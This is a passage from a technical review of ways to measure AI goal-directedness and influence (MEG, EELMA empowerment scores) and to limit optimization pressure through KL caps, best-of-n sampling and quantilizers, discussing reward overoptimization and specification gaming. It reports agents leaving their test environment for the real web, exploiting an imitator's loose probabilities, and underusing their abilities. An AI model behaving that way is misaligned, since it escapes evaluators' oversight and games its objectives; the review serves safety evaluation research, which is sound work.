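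They also object to the use of Dennett's argument. If usefulness justifies attributing a goal, several different attributions may be equally justified. The score then measures how well a model fits the system, rather than a property of the system.

Abel and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about agency in general, arguing that whether something counts as an agent depends on where we draw its boundary, which variables we treat as causes, what we accept as a goal and which changes in behaviour we count as adapting. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this makes agency a matter of perspective, and looks instead for a distinctive way that agents process information.

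The best reply is to accept that the score is relative. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, but people who agree on the frame measure the same speed. Similarly, once researchers agree on the environment, the decisions, the outcome variables and the candidate utility functions, a policy has only one MEG score. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues similarly that the measure makes the interpretation explicit. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using such measures as heuristics in suitable settings, provided that researchers state their assumptions.

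The measure can also distinguish between some of the competing descriptions. For the agent that always returns the dial to 0, the goal "rest at 0" scores 3 bits and "rest at any even number" scores 1. Goals that agree on every tested outcome get the same score, but an experimenter can often design a test where they differ, for example by replacing the cheese with other food.

This reply seems good enough for safety evaluation, where predicting a system matters more than deciding whether it really has goals. The predictions may still fail in new conditions because MEG is calculated only from the situations the system encounters. Nearly identical policies can get very different scores if one different choice at the start leads them to different parts of the environment.

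Uncertainty about beliefs is a harder practical problem. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that we can usually guess what an animal wants, such as food or safety, and so infer what it believes from what it does. With a language model, we are often unsure of both its goals and its beliefs. An agent that always sets a dial to 4 may want 4, or it may want 0 and misread the scale. MEG uses the actual effects of the agent's actions, so it favours the first explanation.

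### Ability and willingness in language models

A system can also miss its goal because it lacks the ability to reach it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as how fully a model uses the abilities it has:

GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result).

In one task, a model must build the tallest two-block tower it can. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm tall, and the model can measure them as often as it likes, but each measurement is noisy. In a separate test, it only has to estimate the height of one block. Simulations use its errors on that test to predict how tall its towers would be if it measured just as carefully when building them. If random towers average 15 cm, careful measurement would give 18 cm, and the model's towers average 17 cm,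 then GD is 2/3.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was only part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but did not take any more. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building specified towers when that was the whole task, but did no better than other models when it also had to plan them.

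Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities. The models ranked in roughly the same order across four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something more general than skill at one task. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its performance, but it still did much worse than its abilities allowed. Much stronger models have since replaced all eight models tested, so the ranking is out of date.

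The method also requires a known goal and accounts only for the one given in the prompt. A model that stops measuring early may be pursuing another goal from its training, such as keeping its answers short.

### Looking at what the model believes

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) address the problem of mistaken beliefs by examining a model's internal representations. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to navigate to a goal square on a grid. They then trained a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the model's activations, to reconstruct the map as the model represents it.

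On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed map. These moves look more like errors about the map than failures to pursue the goal. But some matches would occur by chance, since two of the four possible moves are often equally good. Overall, the real grid predicted the model's moves slightly better than the reconstructed map did. Changing the activations at a single layer didn't reliably change the moves, so it isn't clear that the model uses the map the probe finds.

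The same experiments showed signs of a second aim. When the model needed a key to open a door, it always collected the key and reached the goal. When there was no door and the key was useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. A test that only checked whether the model reached the goal would have revealed little of this, because the model still succeeded 98.9% of the time.

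*Instrumental Choices* (2026) tests for more worrying side aims by measuring how often agents choose instrumentally useful behaviours across seven tasks, both in ordinary conditions and under added pressure. It separates what a model tends to do from what it can do.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask whether models fail consistently, as they would if they were pursuing the wrong goal, or unpredictably. They give a model the same task at least 30 times and split its error into *bias*, how far its typical answer is from the correct one, and *variance*, how much its answers differ from one another:

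error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance).

An agent that should set the dial to 0 but always sets it to 4 scores zero, because its error never varies. It would score higher if it chose a different wrong position each time.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and safety questions. Variance made up a larger share of the models' error when they reasoned longer or took more actions. This held even between longer and shorter attempts at the same question. Among Qwen3 models, the larger ones made more consistent errors than the smaller ones on easy questions, but equally or less consistent errors on the hardest questions.

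Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than steady pursuit of a wrong goal. The score doesn't depend on the size of the total error, so bias can do harm even when it makes up a small share of that error. Consistent errors can also have causes other than a wrong goal. A model that gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question 30 times may have learned the wrong fact.

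## Can influence be estimated for real language-model agents?

Empowerment can't be calculated exactly for an AI agent that browses websites, so Song and colleagues estimate the agent's influence from records of what it did. They call their method EELMA (Estimating Empowerment of Language Model Agents).

EELMA estimates *effective empowerment*, the mutual information between the actions an agent takes under its actual policy and later states. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) introduced the term in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, where they trained simulated robots to help people by increasing the people's influence. They used the actual policy because records of behaviour contain no samples from the more powerful policies an agent might have followed. A capable agent that does very little therefore gets a low score.

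### From text to bits

If every state had a fixed label, an evaluator could estimate the probabilities by counting how often each later state followed each action. Text makes this unreliable. "The agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" describe the same state, but a simple count treats them as two. EELMA uses neural networks instead:

1. Pick a moment in a recorded run and take three texts: what the agent observed, what it did, and what it observed a random number of steps later.
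2. Convert each text into an *embedding*, a list of 32 numbers. A pretrained text encoder, slightly adjusted during training, gives similar numbers to texts with similar meanings.
3. Train one predictor to pick the true later observation from a batch of 256, given the first observation and the action. The wrong candidates come from other runs.
4. Train a second predictor to do the same without the action.
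5. Subtract the second predictor's score for the true later observation from the first predictor's score, and average the difference over all the records.

The training method in steps 3 and 4 is *InfoNCE*, from van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*. Write o for the first observation, a for the action and o* for the later observation. Apart from an error discussed below, the best possible scores are log₂[P(o*|o,a)/P(o*)] with the action and log₂[P(o*|o)/P(o*)] without it. Subtracting removes P(o*) and leaves

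log₂[P(o*|o,a) / P(o*|o)],

which averages to the mutual information.

Suppose the dial always starts at 5 and an agent turns it by a random amount. Someone who sees the turn knows where the dial will stop, so the first score is log₂[1/(1/8)] = 3 bits. Someone who doesn't see the turn can only guess, so the second score is log₂[(1/8)/(1/8)] = 0. The difference is 3 bits, which matches the exact calculation.

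Training the predictors takes about four hours on one graphics processor. For the web experiments, this added about 5% to the cost of running the agents.

### Why the agents need varied goals

Like realised influence, EELMA's score depends on how many goals the agent might have. An agent that reliably sets the dial to the goal in its prompt scores 3 bits if there are eight equally common goals, 1 bit if there are two, and 0 if there is only one.

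Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, gives a formula that explains this:

I(A;S*|s) = H(A|s) − H(A|S*,s).

Here s is the present state, A the action and S* the later state. The last term can't be negative, so the score can't exceed the entropy of the agent's actions. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) use this upper bound instead of estimating the influence itself. They calculate how unpredictable a person's next piece of text is, given the text so far. The bound is easier to calculate, but it is just as high for someone typing at random.

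Song and colleagues therefore gave their agents many different goals, including extra ones that a language model wrote for the web experiments. The goals were only there to vary the agents' behaviour, and EELMA doesn't use them. If the predictors had been given each goal, a competent agent's score would have fallen.

The score thus describes an agent together with a list of goals. A deployed agent that does the same job every day might get a low score from its logs, even if it could do much more. *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (Garg, Myers and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in estimating maximum empowerment for a simulated four-legged robot with a ball. In one dataset, robots near the ball nearly always dribbled it. When the method stayed too close to this recorded behaviour, estimated empowerment dropped at the ball, where the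 robot should have had the most options.

### Why some estimates are negative

Mutual information can't be negative, but some of EELMA's estimates are. Small samples are one cause. Another is that a predictor choosing among candidates needs only relative scores. Adding 2 to all its scores for a particular observation and action leaves its choices unchanged, so training can't determine their overall level. The first predictor's scores therefore contain an arbitrary offset C₁(o,a), the second's contain another, C₂(o), and the difference becomes

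log₂[P(o*|o,a) / P(o*|o)] + C₁(o,a) − C₂(o).

If an action's true influence is 0.1 bits and C₁ is 0.3 bits lower than C₂, the estimate is −0.2 bits.

Song and colleagues acknowledge the offsets but say that both vanish at the best solution as the number of candidates grows without limit. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues, 2025) conflicts with this, showing that InfoNCE leaves the offset undetermined for any number of candidates. To fix this, Ryu and colleagues add a "none of these" option and sometimes present a batch with no true match. Raising all the scores would then make "none of these" look less likely, so training can determine the right level. This greatly reduced the bias in their tests, but EELMA uses InfoNCE without these changes.

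The estimate can also be too high. It subtracts one InfoNCE lower bound on mutual information from another, and the difference between two lower bounds isn't necessarily a lower bound. In one of Song and colleagues' games, the average estimate was 0.149 bits, while direct counting gave 0.134.

A constant offset wouldn't change any ranking. But these offsets can vary with the observation and the action, so they are most likely to distort comparisons between individual actions.

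### Tests in two small games

Song and colleagues first tested EELMA on two text-based games where they could also estimate empowerment by direct counting. In Gridworld, GPT-4o-mini moved around a 5 × 5 grid containing boxes. In Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved four disks among three rods without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. EELMA's ranking of each game's states by empowerment agreed well with the ranking from direct counting, with rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94, where 1 means identical rankings. The Gridworld score was very low when fixed boxes trapped the agent, higher when there was a way out, and highest when the agent could move the boxes.

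The researchers then had a small language model reword every observation. In Gridworld, the estimate from direct counting fell from 0.134 bits to 0.011, while EELMA gave 0.155. The Tower of Hanoi results are hard to reconcile. EELMA's typical error for individual states was only 0.127 bits, which suggests that its estimates stayed accurate. But its average estimate fell from 0.223 bits to 0.025, when the true average was 0.295. An average that is 0.27 bits too low implies a typical error at least that large across the same states. Song and colleagues accept that the rewording substantially degraded the Hanoi estimates.

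The text encoder also affects the result. With reworded Gridworld observations, the typical error was 0.107 bits when the researchers left the encoder unchanged and 0.056 bits when they adjusted it slightly. When they retrained all of it, or just its last two layers, training collapsed.

They also asked another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to judge empowerment from a definition and a summary of the data. Its figures were 10 to 25 times too high, but the test wasn't fair because the prompt asked for a score from 0 to 10 rather than a value in bits.

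### Do higher scores go with better performance?

Song and colleagues' main hypothesis is that effective empowerment indicates general ability. Myers and colleagues provide some support by proving that high effective empowerment guarantees a certain average reward over long horizons. Their proof assumes that rewards are spread evenly over all states and that every state stays reachable. Real tasks rarely meet these conditions. For example, people want only a few of the states a website could be in, and an agent may be unable to undo a deletion. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for maximum empowerment and show that it fails when rewards are uneven. A highly empowered state may then give an agent no advantage in adapting to a new goal. The evidence for the hypothesis is therefore mainly experimental.

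In the games, score and reward rose and fell together. When agents weren't told to reason step by step before acting, their score fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in Gridworld and from 0.29 to 0.09 in Tower of Hanoi. The figures alone don't show whether the agents repeated one move or made varied moves that had no effect. Letting agents see their last three responses raised the Hanoi score from about 0.3 to 0.4 bits. Larger Qwen2.5 models scored higher than smaller ones, but the Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 families showed no such pattern.

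The researchers then tested GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, o3 and Qwen2.5-32B on WebArena, a benchmark built from working copies of websites. They report rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94 between score and reward on a code-hosting site (GitLab), a copy of Reddit and a shop's administration pages. The relationship was flat on the fourth site, an online shop. The comparison covers only four models, and a rank correlation over four untied points can't equal 0.83 or 0.94, so these figures must come from more than one point per model or from a different statistic.

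The reward in these comparisons counts a success for less the more steps it took, which makes a large difference for o3.

| Site | GPT-4o success rate | o3 success rate | GPT-4o score | o3 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab | 14.4% | 12.2% | 0.51 bits | 0.38 bits |
| Reddit | 14.2% | 17.1% | 0.71 bits | 0.39 bits |
| Shop administration | 14.8% | 17.0% | 0.46 bits | 0.36 bits |
| Shop | 12.8% | 15.0% | 0.69 bits | 0.55 bits |

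o3 completed more tasks than GPT-4o on three of the four sites, but its estimated influence was lower on all four. It usually took more steps, and an agent that works in smaller steps may have less influence per action even if it gets more done. The differences in success are small, with o3 ahead by at most four tasks on any site. Still, a ranking based only on task completion would probably not put GPT-4o first.

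### When the score rises for the wrong reasons

On the Reddit tasks, Qwen2.5-32B performed poorly, but its influence score was about as high as those of GPT-4o-mini and o3. In 41% of its runs it left the test environment for outside pages, most often the real reddit.com, apparently because it confused the copy with the original. These visits raised its score because its actions now led to many more places. A safety evaluator might well want to detect an agent leaving its test environment, but the score alone would not have revealed this. Qwen's score wasn't unusually high overall, only high for an agent that performed so poorly.

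The flat result for the shop probably has a different cause. A typical task was to find the price range of a Canon photo printer. Song and colleagues suggest that the difficulty was in reasoning about the prices, not in reaching the right pages. An agent that opens the right page but reports the wrong price has navigated the site just as effectively as one that reports the right price.

The clearest failure came from τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle customer-service requests by calling software tools. On airline tasks, the scores of three Qwen2.5 models rose with model size, from 0.59 to 0.71 to 0.74 bits, matching the order of their rewards. This is weak evidence, because three models fall into the right order by chance one time in six, and their pass rates ranged only from 28% to 34%, a difference of about three tasks out of 50.

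The ranking reversed on retail tasks, where the models passed only 3% to 7% of the time. Smaller models invented many different invalid tool calls, which produced many different error messages. Since each message depended on the call, EELMA measured a strong link between actions and later observations. An agent could produce the same link by typing nonsense into a search box that repeats the query in its reply. Counting only the customers' orders and accounts as the outcome would remove this effect, but someone would have to choose those variables for each environment.

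### Comparison with measures of variety

A simpler approach would be to measure how varied an agent's behaviour is. Song and colleagues compared EELMA with five such measures, pooling the results from all the models and sites. The table gives each measure's rank correlation with reward.

| Measure | WebArena (16 points) | τ-bench (6 points) |
|---|---|---|
| EELMA | 0.39 | 0.71 |
| Entropy of the states visited | 0.16 | −0.71 |
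| Entropy of the actions | 0.09 | −0.54 |
| Share of possible states visited | −0.04 | −0.20 |
| Length of the run | −0.12 | −0.54 |
| Unique-state ratio | −0.38 | 0.60 |

EELMA did best in both columns. The entropy measures did badly on τ-bench because they give higher scores to erratic behaviour, and the more capable models made fewer distinct tool calls. Path entropy also gives higher scores to erratic behaviour.

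However, EELMA's own correlations are weak evidence. If the variables were unrelated, a correlation at least as far from zero as 0.39 would still occur about one time in seven with 16 points, as would one at least as far from zero as 0.71 with six points. Much of the τ-bench correlation must also come from the difference between airline and retail tasks, because the results for airline tasks alone and retail tasks alone point in opposite directions.

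The WebArena correlation is much lower when the sites are pooled than on three of the sites separately, which suggests that scores depend heavily on the site. For example, o3 scored 0.55 bits on the shop and GPT-4o scored 0.51 on GitLab, even though GPT-4o earned more reward on GitLab than o3 did on the shop. Evaluators should compare scores only within the same environment.

### A successful login

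EELMA can also score a single action, which might help an evaluator find the moments when an agent gains power. To test this, Song and colleagues removed the automatic login from the shop's administration pages, so the agent had to find a username and password on another page and type them in. GPT-4o succeeded in 137 of 182 runs when it could see its previous step, but in none of the 20 runs when it couldn't. GPT-4o-mini failed in all 182 of its runs.

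Averaged by run, typing valid credentials scored 0.268 bits and typing invalid ones scored −0.094. The difference was clear for passwords, at 0.154 bits against −0.112. The difference for usernames could have been due to chance, partly because the agent typed only 22 invalid ones. A valid username also gives no access without the right password. Logging in carried no reward, so the score reflected the importance of this step without anyone labelling it.

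The result is promising, but the researchers already knew which actions to compare. A monitor would have to find the logins among the agent's other actions, and the experiment doesn't show how many ordinary clicks score as high. In the standard version of the same site, GPT-4o's average action scored 0.46 bits, more than a valid login did here. The two figures come from different experiments, so their offsets may differ, but they suggest that a simple cut-off could miss logins or flag many harmless actions.

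The test also shows little about whether agents seek power. Song and colleagues' standard WebArena prompt gives the address of the page with the passwords, and the agent needed to log in to do its task.

### Influence through other people

Song and colleagues say that empowerment doesn't capture indirect influence over what others believe, decide and do. EELMA can measure how an agent's words affected a customer's reply if the reply appears in the conversation, but it can't measure what the customer does after the conversation ends, because the records don't include it.

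Oberman's model of advice suggests that some of this influence would be hard to detect even with better records. A message can make someone more reliant on an adviser while recommending exactly what they would have done anyway. For example, a flattering message might tell a driver to take their usual route. The driver would have taken that route without the message, so comparing actions at that point would not reveal the influence. It appears only later, when the adviser recommends a different route. The model is theoretical, and nobody appears to have estimated its quantities for real users.

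### Older models and shorter tasks

The models that Song and colleagues tested are far behind those of late 2026. They also included GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. GPT-4o came out in 2024, and o3, the newest OpenAI model tested, came out in spring 2025. On WebArena, none of the OpenAI models tested completed more than about 17% of the tasks on any site.

The runs were also short. Successful ones averaged 14 to 22 steps, with at most 4,096 tokens of web page per step, or roughly 90,000 tokens in all. By comparison, *Moving Generality from Model to Modeler* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra and other agents on building models that monitor the condition of machines. The strongest agent's runs averaged 32 minutes and about 2.8 million tokens.

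Longer runs make it harder to link an action to its effects. Song and colleagues used a discount of 0.9 for one of their Tower of Hanoi calculations, which puts the later observation nine steps after the action on average. At that discount, an agent that creates an account in its first minute and uses it half an hour later would get little credit for creating it. A longer horizon would help, but it would also include more unrelated events, so the predictors would probably need more data.

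No one seems to have repeated the experiments on newer language-model agents. Garg and colleagues came closest to an outside test by adapting EELMA's method to simulated robots. They found its estimates reasonable but noisy, and accurate only for coarse trends. One of the other methods they adapted gave nearly every state the maximum score, and another gave almost unlimited values. They judged all the estimates by eye, because nobody can calculate the true values for robots that move continuously.

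### Scaling up to larger worlds

*Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, October 2026) reports estimates of maximum empowerment in much larger environments than earlier work had. The method trains two policies together. One learns *skills*, ways of acting that lead to recognisably different futures. The more skills a state allows, the higher its estimated empowerment. The other policy learns to reach states with high estimates. Since the learned skills may not be the best possible, the method aims for a lower bound on maximum empowerment.

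They tested it in Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, where each observation consists of 1,345 numbers. After a billion steps of training with no reward from the game, the agent unlocked 7 or 8 of the 22 achievements per run. Earlier agents trained without game rewards unlocked about 5.5. As the empowerment estimate rose, the agent began to gather materials, make tools, fight off enemies and build shelters, which are the sorts of behaviour we would expect if arguments about power-seeking are correct.

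However, the result depends on what counts as an outcome. In Crafter, Ji and colleagues counted only the agent's inventory. If they had included its health, the agent could have gained empowerment by learning to injure itself. But an agent that tries to gain control over its inventory will collect things, so the choice of outcome partly explains why the agent gathered resources.

A simulated robot with a ball shows the same dependence. When all 42 variables counted, including its joint angles, the robot walked to the middle of the arena and ignored the ball. When only the ball's position counted, the robot went to the ball and kicked it in different directions, depending on the skill it was using. With many continuous variables, one version of the method also gave high mutual information estimates for tiny, meaningless movements. The researchers therefore checked every estimate against another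 measure, such as the robot's distance from the ball or the number of achievements.

Their experiments included no language models. Applying the method to an AI agent in an office would require a list of what counts as an outcome, such as files, permissions and bank balances. The agent would also need to practise on a copy of the office, because the method estimates what an agent could do by having it try.

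## Can a limit be set on how hard a system optimizes?

Estimating an agent's influence after the fact is difficult, but before anyone uses a model, its developers decide how strongly to select among its outputs. They often measure this *optimization pressure* as the KL divergence of the new model's outputs from the starting model's. If too much pressure is dangerous, capping this divergence might limit optimization.

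### The price of picking the best of n

*Best-of-n sampling* draws n answers from the starting model, scores each with a reward model (a network trained to predict which answers people prefer) and keeps the highest-scoring one. To find the KL divergence, we give every answer a rank u, the proportion of the starting model's answers that score lower. A single draw is equally likely to have any rank from 0 to 1.

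1. The best of n answers ranks below u only if all n answers do, which has probability uⁿ.
2. The best answer's rank therefore has density nuⁿ⁻¹, compared with 1 for a single draw.
3. The KL divergence is the average of ln(nuⁿ⁻¹), or ln n + (n − 1) ln u, over the best answers.
4. The average of ln u is −1/n, so

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

For n = 1,000, this is 5.91 nats, or 8.5 bits. Yudkowsky's measure scores an answer of rank u as −ln(1 − u), which averages 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/1,000 = 7.49 nats, or 10.8 bits. Part of the gap arises because Yudkowsky's measure also counts luck, so even a single random draw averages 1 nat. Subtracting that 1 nat still leaves 6.49 nats, compared with 5.91 for the same selection.

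The direction of the KL divergence matters even more. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives a bound of n − 1 − ln n for KL in the opposite direction, which is 992 nats for n = 1,000.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula for best-of-n, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. If we draw 1,000 random dial positions and keep the one closest to 0, we almost certainly get 0. The formula gives a divergence of 8.5 bits, but the true figure is 3 bits because most of the draws repeat earlier ones. The formula is nearly exact when repeats are very unlikely, as with long written answers. It can be far too high for yes-or-no answers, where the true divergence never exceeds 1 bit if both answers are equally likely at first.

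### When a higher score brings worse results

A reward model is only a proxy for what people want, and selecting strongly for high reward also picks out answers whose scores are too high. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the standard measurements of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used one large reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller reward models on its labels, optimized GPT-3 models against the smaller ones, and then scored the results with the large one.

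Let d be the square root of the KL divergence in nats. The gain in true score followed

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and

R = d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β depend on the proxy. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β). At twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence, the gain has disappeared. Gao and colleagues chose this curve using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

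Reinforcement learning took far more KL than best-of-n to improve the answers, and also far more to make them worse. A KL cap that suits one method may therefore be wrong for the other, and Gao and colleagues advise against using KL to compare how much different methods optimize. Adding a KL penalty during training had much the same effect as stopping early, though they warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

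Some later training methods learn from people's preferences without a separate reward model, but they don't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the 2022 curve for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgements standing in for the true score.

More preference data should make stronger optimization worthwhile, and Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much stronger. In their model, the true rewards of possible answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The developer has M comparisons between pairs of answers, and a proportion p of all answers is relevant to a given prompt. With a KL budget of K nats, the average gain is at most

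σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

The first limit applies even if the developer knows every true reward. At 5.91 nats, this limit is 3.44σ, while picking the truly best of 1,000 answers gains 3.24σ. The second limit arises because M comparisons can cover at most 2M answers. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the second limit by only 37%. Once K passes roughly ln(pM), more optimization pressure can add little further gain.

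Gao's curves fall, though, where the theory predicts a plateau. Aouad and colleagues' proof that the limit is nearly achievable uses an ideal proxy, equal to the best estimate of the true reward given the data. Optimizing that proxy can't make the average result worse, a guarantee that real reward models don't have.

An empirical test of the link used a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The best true gain closely followed the square root of ln M, but for the smallest proxy, ln M fitted almost as well (R² of 0.990, against 0.992 for the square root). The larger proxies gave clearer support for the square root when the preference labels had no noise.

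### What fits inside a small KL budget

KL divergence averages the logarithms of probability ratios, so a model can make a rare action much more common while adding little to the divergence. Raising the action's probability from one in a million to one in a hundred adds only 0.08 nats. Taking the action every time would add 13.8 nats, but if the model did so on only one prompt in a thousand, the average over prompts would be 0.014 nats.

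Over an agent's lifetime, the KL divergence is the expected sum of the divergences at each step, so longer tasks raise the total. An allowance of 0.01 nats per step adds up to 20 nats over 2,000 steps. If the agent can use all 20 nats on a single step, it can take with certainty an action that the starting model would take once in 485 million tries.

The starting model is also usually an imitation of people we trust, rather than a trusted policy itself. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that staying close to the imitator doesn't guarantee staying close to the people. Suppose the people never take a certain action, but the imitator can't rule it out and gives it a probability of 0.1%. An agent that copies the imitator exactly then has infinite divergence from the people, even though its divergence from the imitator is zero.

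Their main theorem concerns new situations. One possible hypothesis is that people behave normally until some unprecedented event, and then do whatever maximizes the agent's reward. Before the event, this hypothesis makes the same predictions as one in which people always behave normally, so no amount of training data can distinguish the two. An ideal Bayesian imitator gives it less weight only because it takes longer to state. If the extra description is b bits long, the agent can start maximizing reward after the event while adding about b bits to its KL divergence from the imitator. More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that are still unprecedented, which happens extremely slowly.

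Neural networks only approximate ideal Bayesian prediction. Cohen and colleagues trained an agent from the language model Mixtral-8x7B. They found that Mixtral tended not to assign very low probabilities to simple behaviours, and that the agent exploited this. The result was bad but not catastrophic, and they say the systems of the time were too weak to show the full failure. They propose an imitator that asks for help when uncertain, but nobody can run the ideal version.

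### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's *quantilizer* limits the probability ratio itself instead of its average logarithm. It starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, and ranks them by expected utility. It then picks at random from the top fraction q, where actions keep their relative probabilities from the trusted distribution (MIRI, *New paper*, 2015).

No action then becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the trusted distribution, so the expected harm is also at most 1/q times what it was. This holds for any harm whose value is never negative, even one that nobody thought to measure.

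With q = 0.01, a quantilizer can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million action to at most one in 10,000. Its KL divergence is ln 100 = 4.6 nats, over fifty times the 0.08 nats in the earlier example, where the same action's probability rose to one in a hundred. A system with a larger KL divergence can therefore have a much better guarantee against rare disasters.

Best-of-n sampling also has this kind of guarantee, because it makes no answer more than n times as likely. Picking the best of 1,000 answers has the same worst-case multiplier as a quantilizer with q = 0.001. The quantilizer does slightly better by the ranking both use to choose answers, averaging 0.9995 against 0.9990. This is consistent with Taylor's proof that quantilizing is optimal among strategies with the same limit on that multiplier.

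Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, examines when the guarantee applies. Suppose the true result is the stated reward plus a hidden part that is never positive, and people's demonstrations lose k points on average through the hidden part. The quantilizer then loses at most k/q points. If hidden benefits can also be unlimited, the guarantee disappears. A few very beneficial actions might offset people's harmful ones on average, and the quantilizer might keep the harmful actions and drop the beneficial ones. If hidden losses have a maximum size instead, either plain imitation or full optimization has a better guarantee.

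Carey tested quantilizers on a car stuck between two hills, a hopping robot and video pinball, each with a flawed stated reward. The quantilizers did better on the true goal than full optimization in all three. Compared with plain imitation, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 did substantially better on the hopping robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse on the car and on pinball, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. The pinball data held 380 recorded games, so the top 1% was only about four games, which is very little to learn from.

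Quantilizing also gives a weaker limit when it is repeated. If an agent quantilizes ten decisions separately with q = 0.1, a particular sequence of ten actions can become up to 10¹⁰ times as likely. Quantilizing whole plans avoids this, but requires a trusted distribution over plans. If that distribution comes from an imitator, Cohen's objection applies again, because the quantilizer multiplies whatever probability the imitator gives to things that people would never do.

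Another objection is that a quantilizer can act like a perfect optimizer limited to short plans. With q = 2⁻ⁿ and random strings as the starting distribution, a quantilizer does as well as the best n-bit plan, give or take a constant. A few thousand bits can hold a program that does a great deal of harm. This is a good reason not to start from random strings, but the objection is weaker if the starting distribution consists of ordinary human actions, because a plan can be short and still be one that hardly anyone would carry out.

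### How many bits would a safe objective need?

The limits described so far apply to the agent, but one could instead try to give it an objective good enough to withstand unlimited optimization. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) calculate a minimum amount of information about the true reward that such an objective would need.

Their agent knows exactly how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. Performance counts as catastrophic if the expected true reward falls below a threshold V. Let v be a small number that reflects how well the agent would do, by the true reward, if it optimized an arbitrary objective. (Formally, v is the mean true reward in that case plus half its standard deviation.) Let a be the *attainability* of the most attainable outcome, meaning the average probability that a capable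 agent could bring it about. To avoid catastrophe, the proxy must carry at least

(1/a) × D(V‖v)

bits about the true reward, where D(V‖v) is the KL divergence between two yes-or-no events with probabilities V and v.

To see where the formula comes from, suppose one outcome in 1,000 is safe and one in 100 is attainable, but the designer doesn't know which when writing the proxy.

1. Sort the outcomes at random into 100 groups. One group, unknown to the designer, will turn out to be the attainable one.
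2. The agent will pick the outcome in that group that the proxy ranks highest.
3. To be safe half the time, the proxy must put a safe outcome at the top of about half the groups. By chance, it would do so in one group in 1,000.
4. Going from 1/1,000 to 1/2 takes D(0.5‖0.001) = 4 bits per group. The rewards of different outcomes are independent, so the groups' bits add up to about 400.

Marklund and colleagues argue that the amount of data required would be prohibitive in practice. Describing one complete outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and a designer might need to describe millions or billions of safe outcomes as contingency plans.

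The formula counts the bits needed to pick out some safe outcome, which may be far fewer than the bits needed to describe every outcome in full. If one random outcome in 2¹⁰⁰ is safe, V is 0.5 and attainability is one in a billion, the minimum is about 49 billion bits, or 6 gigabytes. That is a lot to collect from human judgements, but not astronomical. Nobody has measured either quantity for a real system.

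The theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome gives the agent no information about the value of any other. An extension allows clusters of outcomes with the same value and defines attainability for whole clusters. Marklund and colleagues argue that this changes little, because similar outcomes should be attainable in the same circumstances. This seems doubtful for broad clusters. Any exact record of next year's electricity supply is almost impossible to bring about, but a capable operator can nearly always produce some record in which the power stays on. Attainability for that cluster is close to 1, so the operator no longer needs a billion contingency plans.

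The theorem also assumes that what people value is independent of what is attainable, and that the designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns about its environment. It does not cover feedback during deployment, which Marklund and colleagues suggest as a possible remedy.

### The benefit of moderate pressure

Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, which they call *Goldilocks' Law*. Start from a uniform distribution P₀ over the best policies available to someone who knows nothing about the environment or the true reward. Then choose the distribution P that maximizes

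λ × (expected proxy reward) − D(P‖P₀).

The number λ is the optimization pressure. However few bits the designer can provide, some proxy and some λ above zero give a better true result than the starting policies, as long as some of those policies are sometimes better than others.

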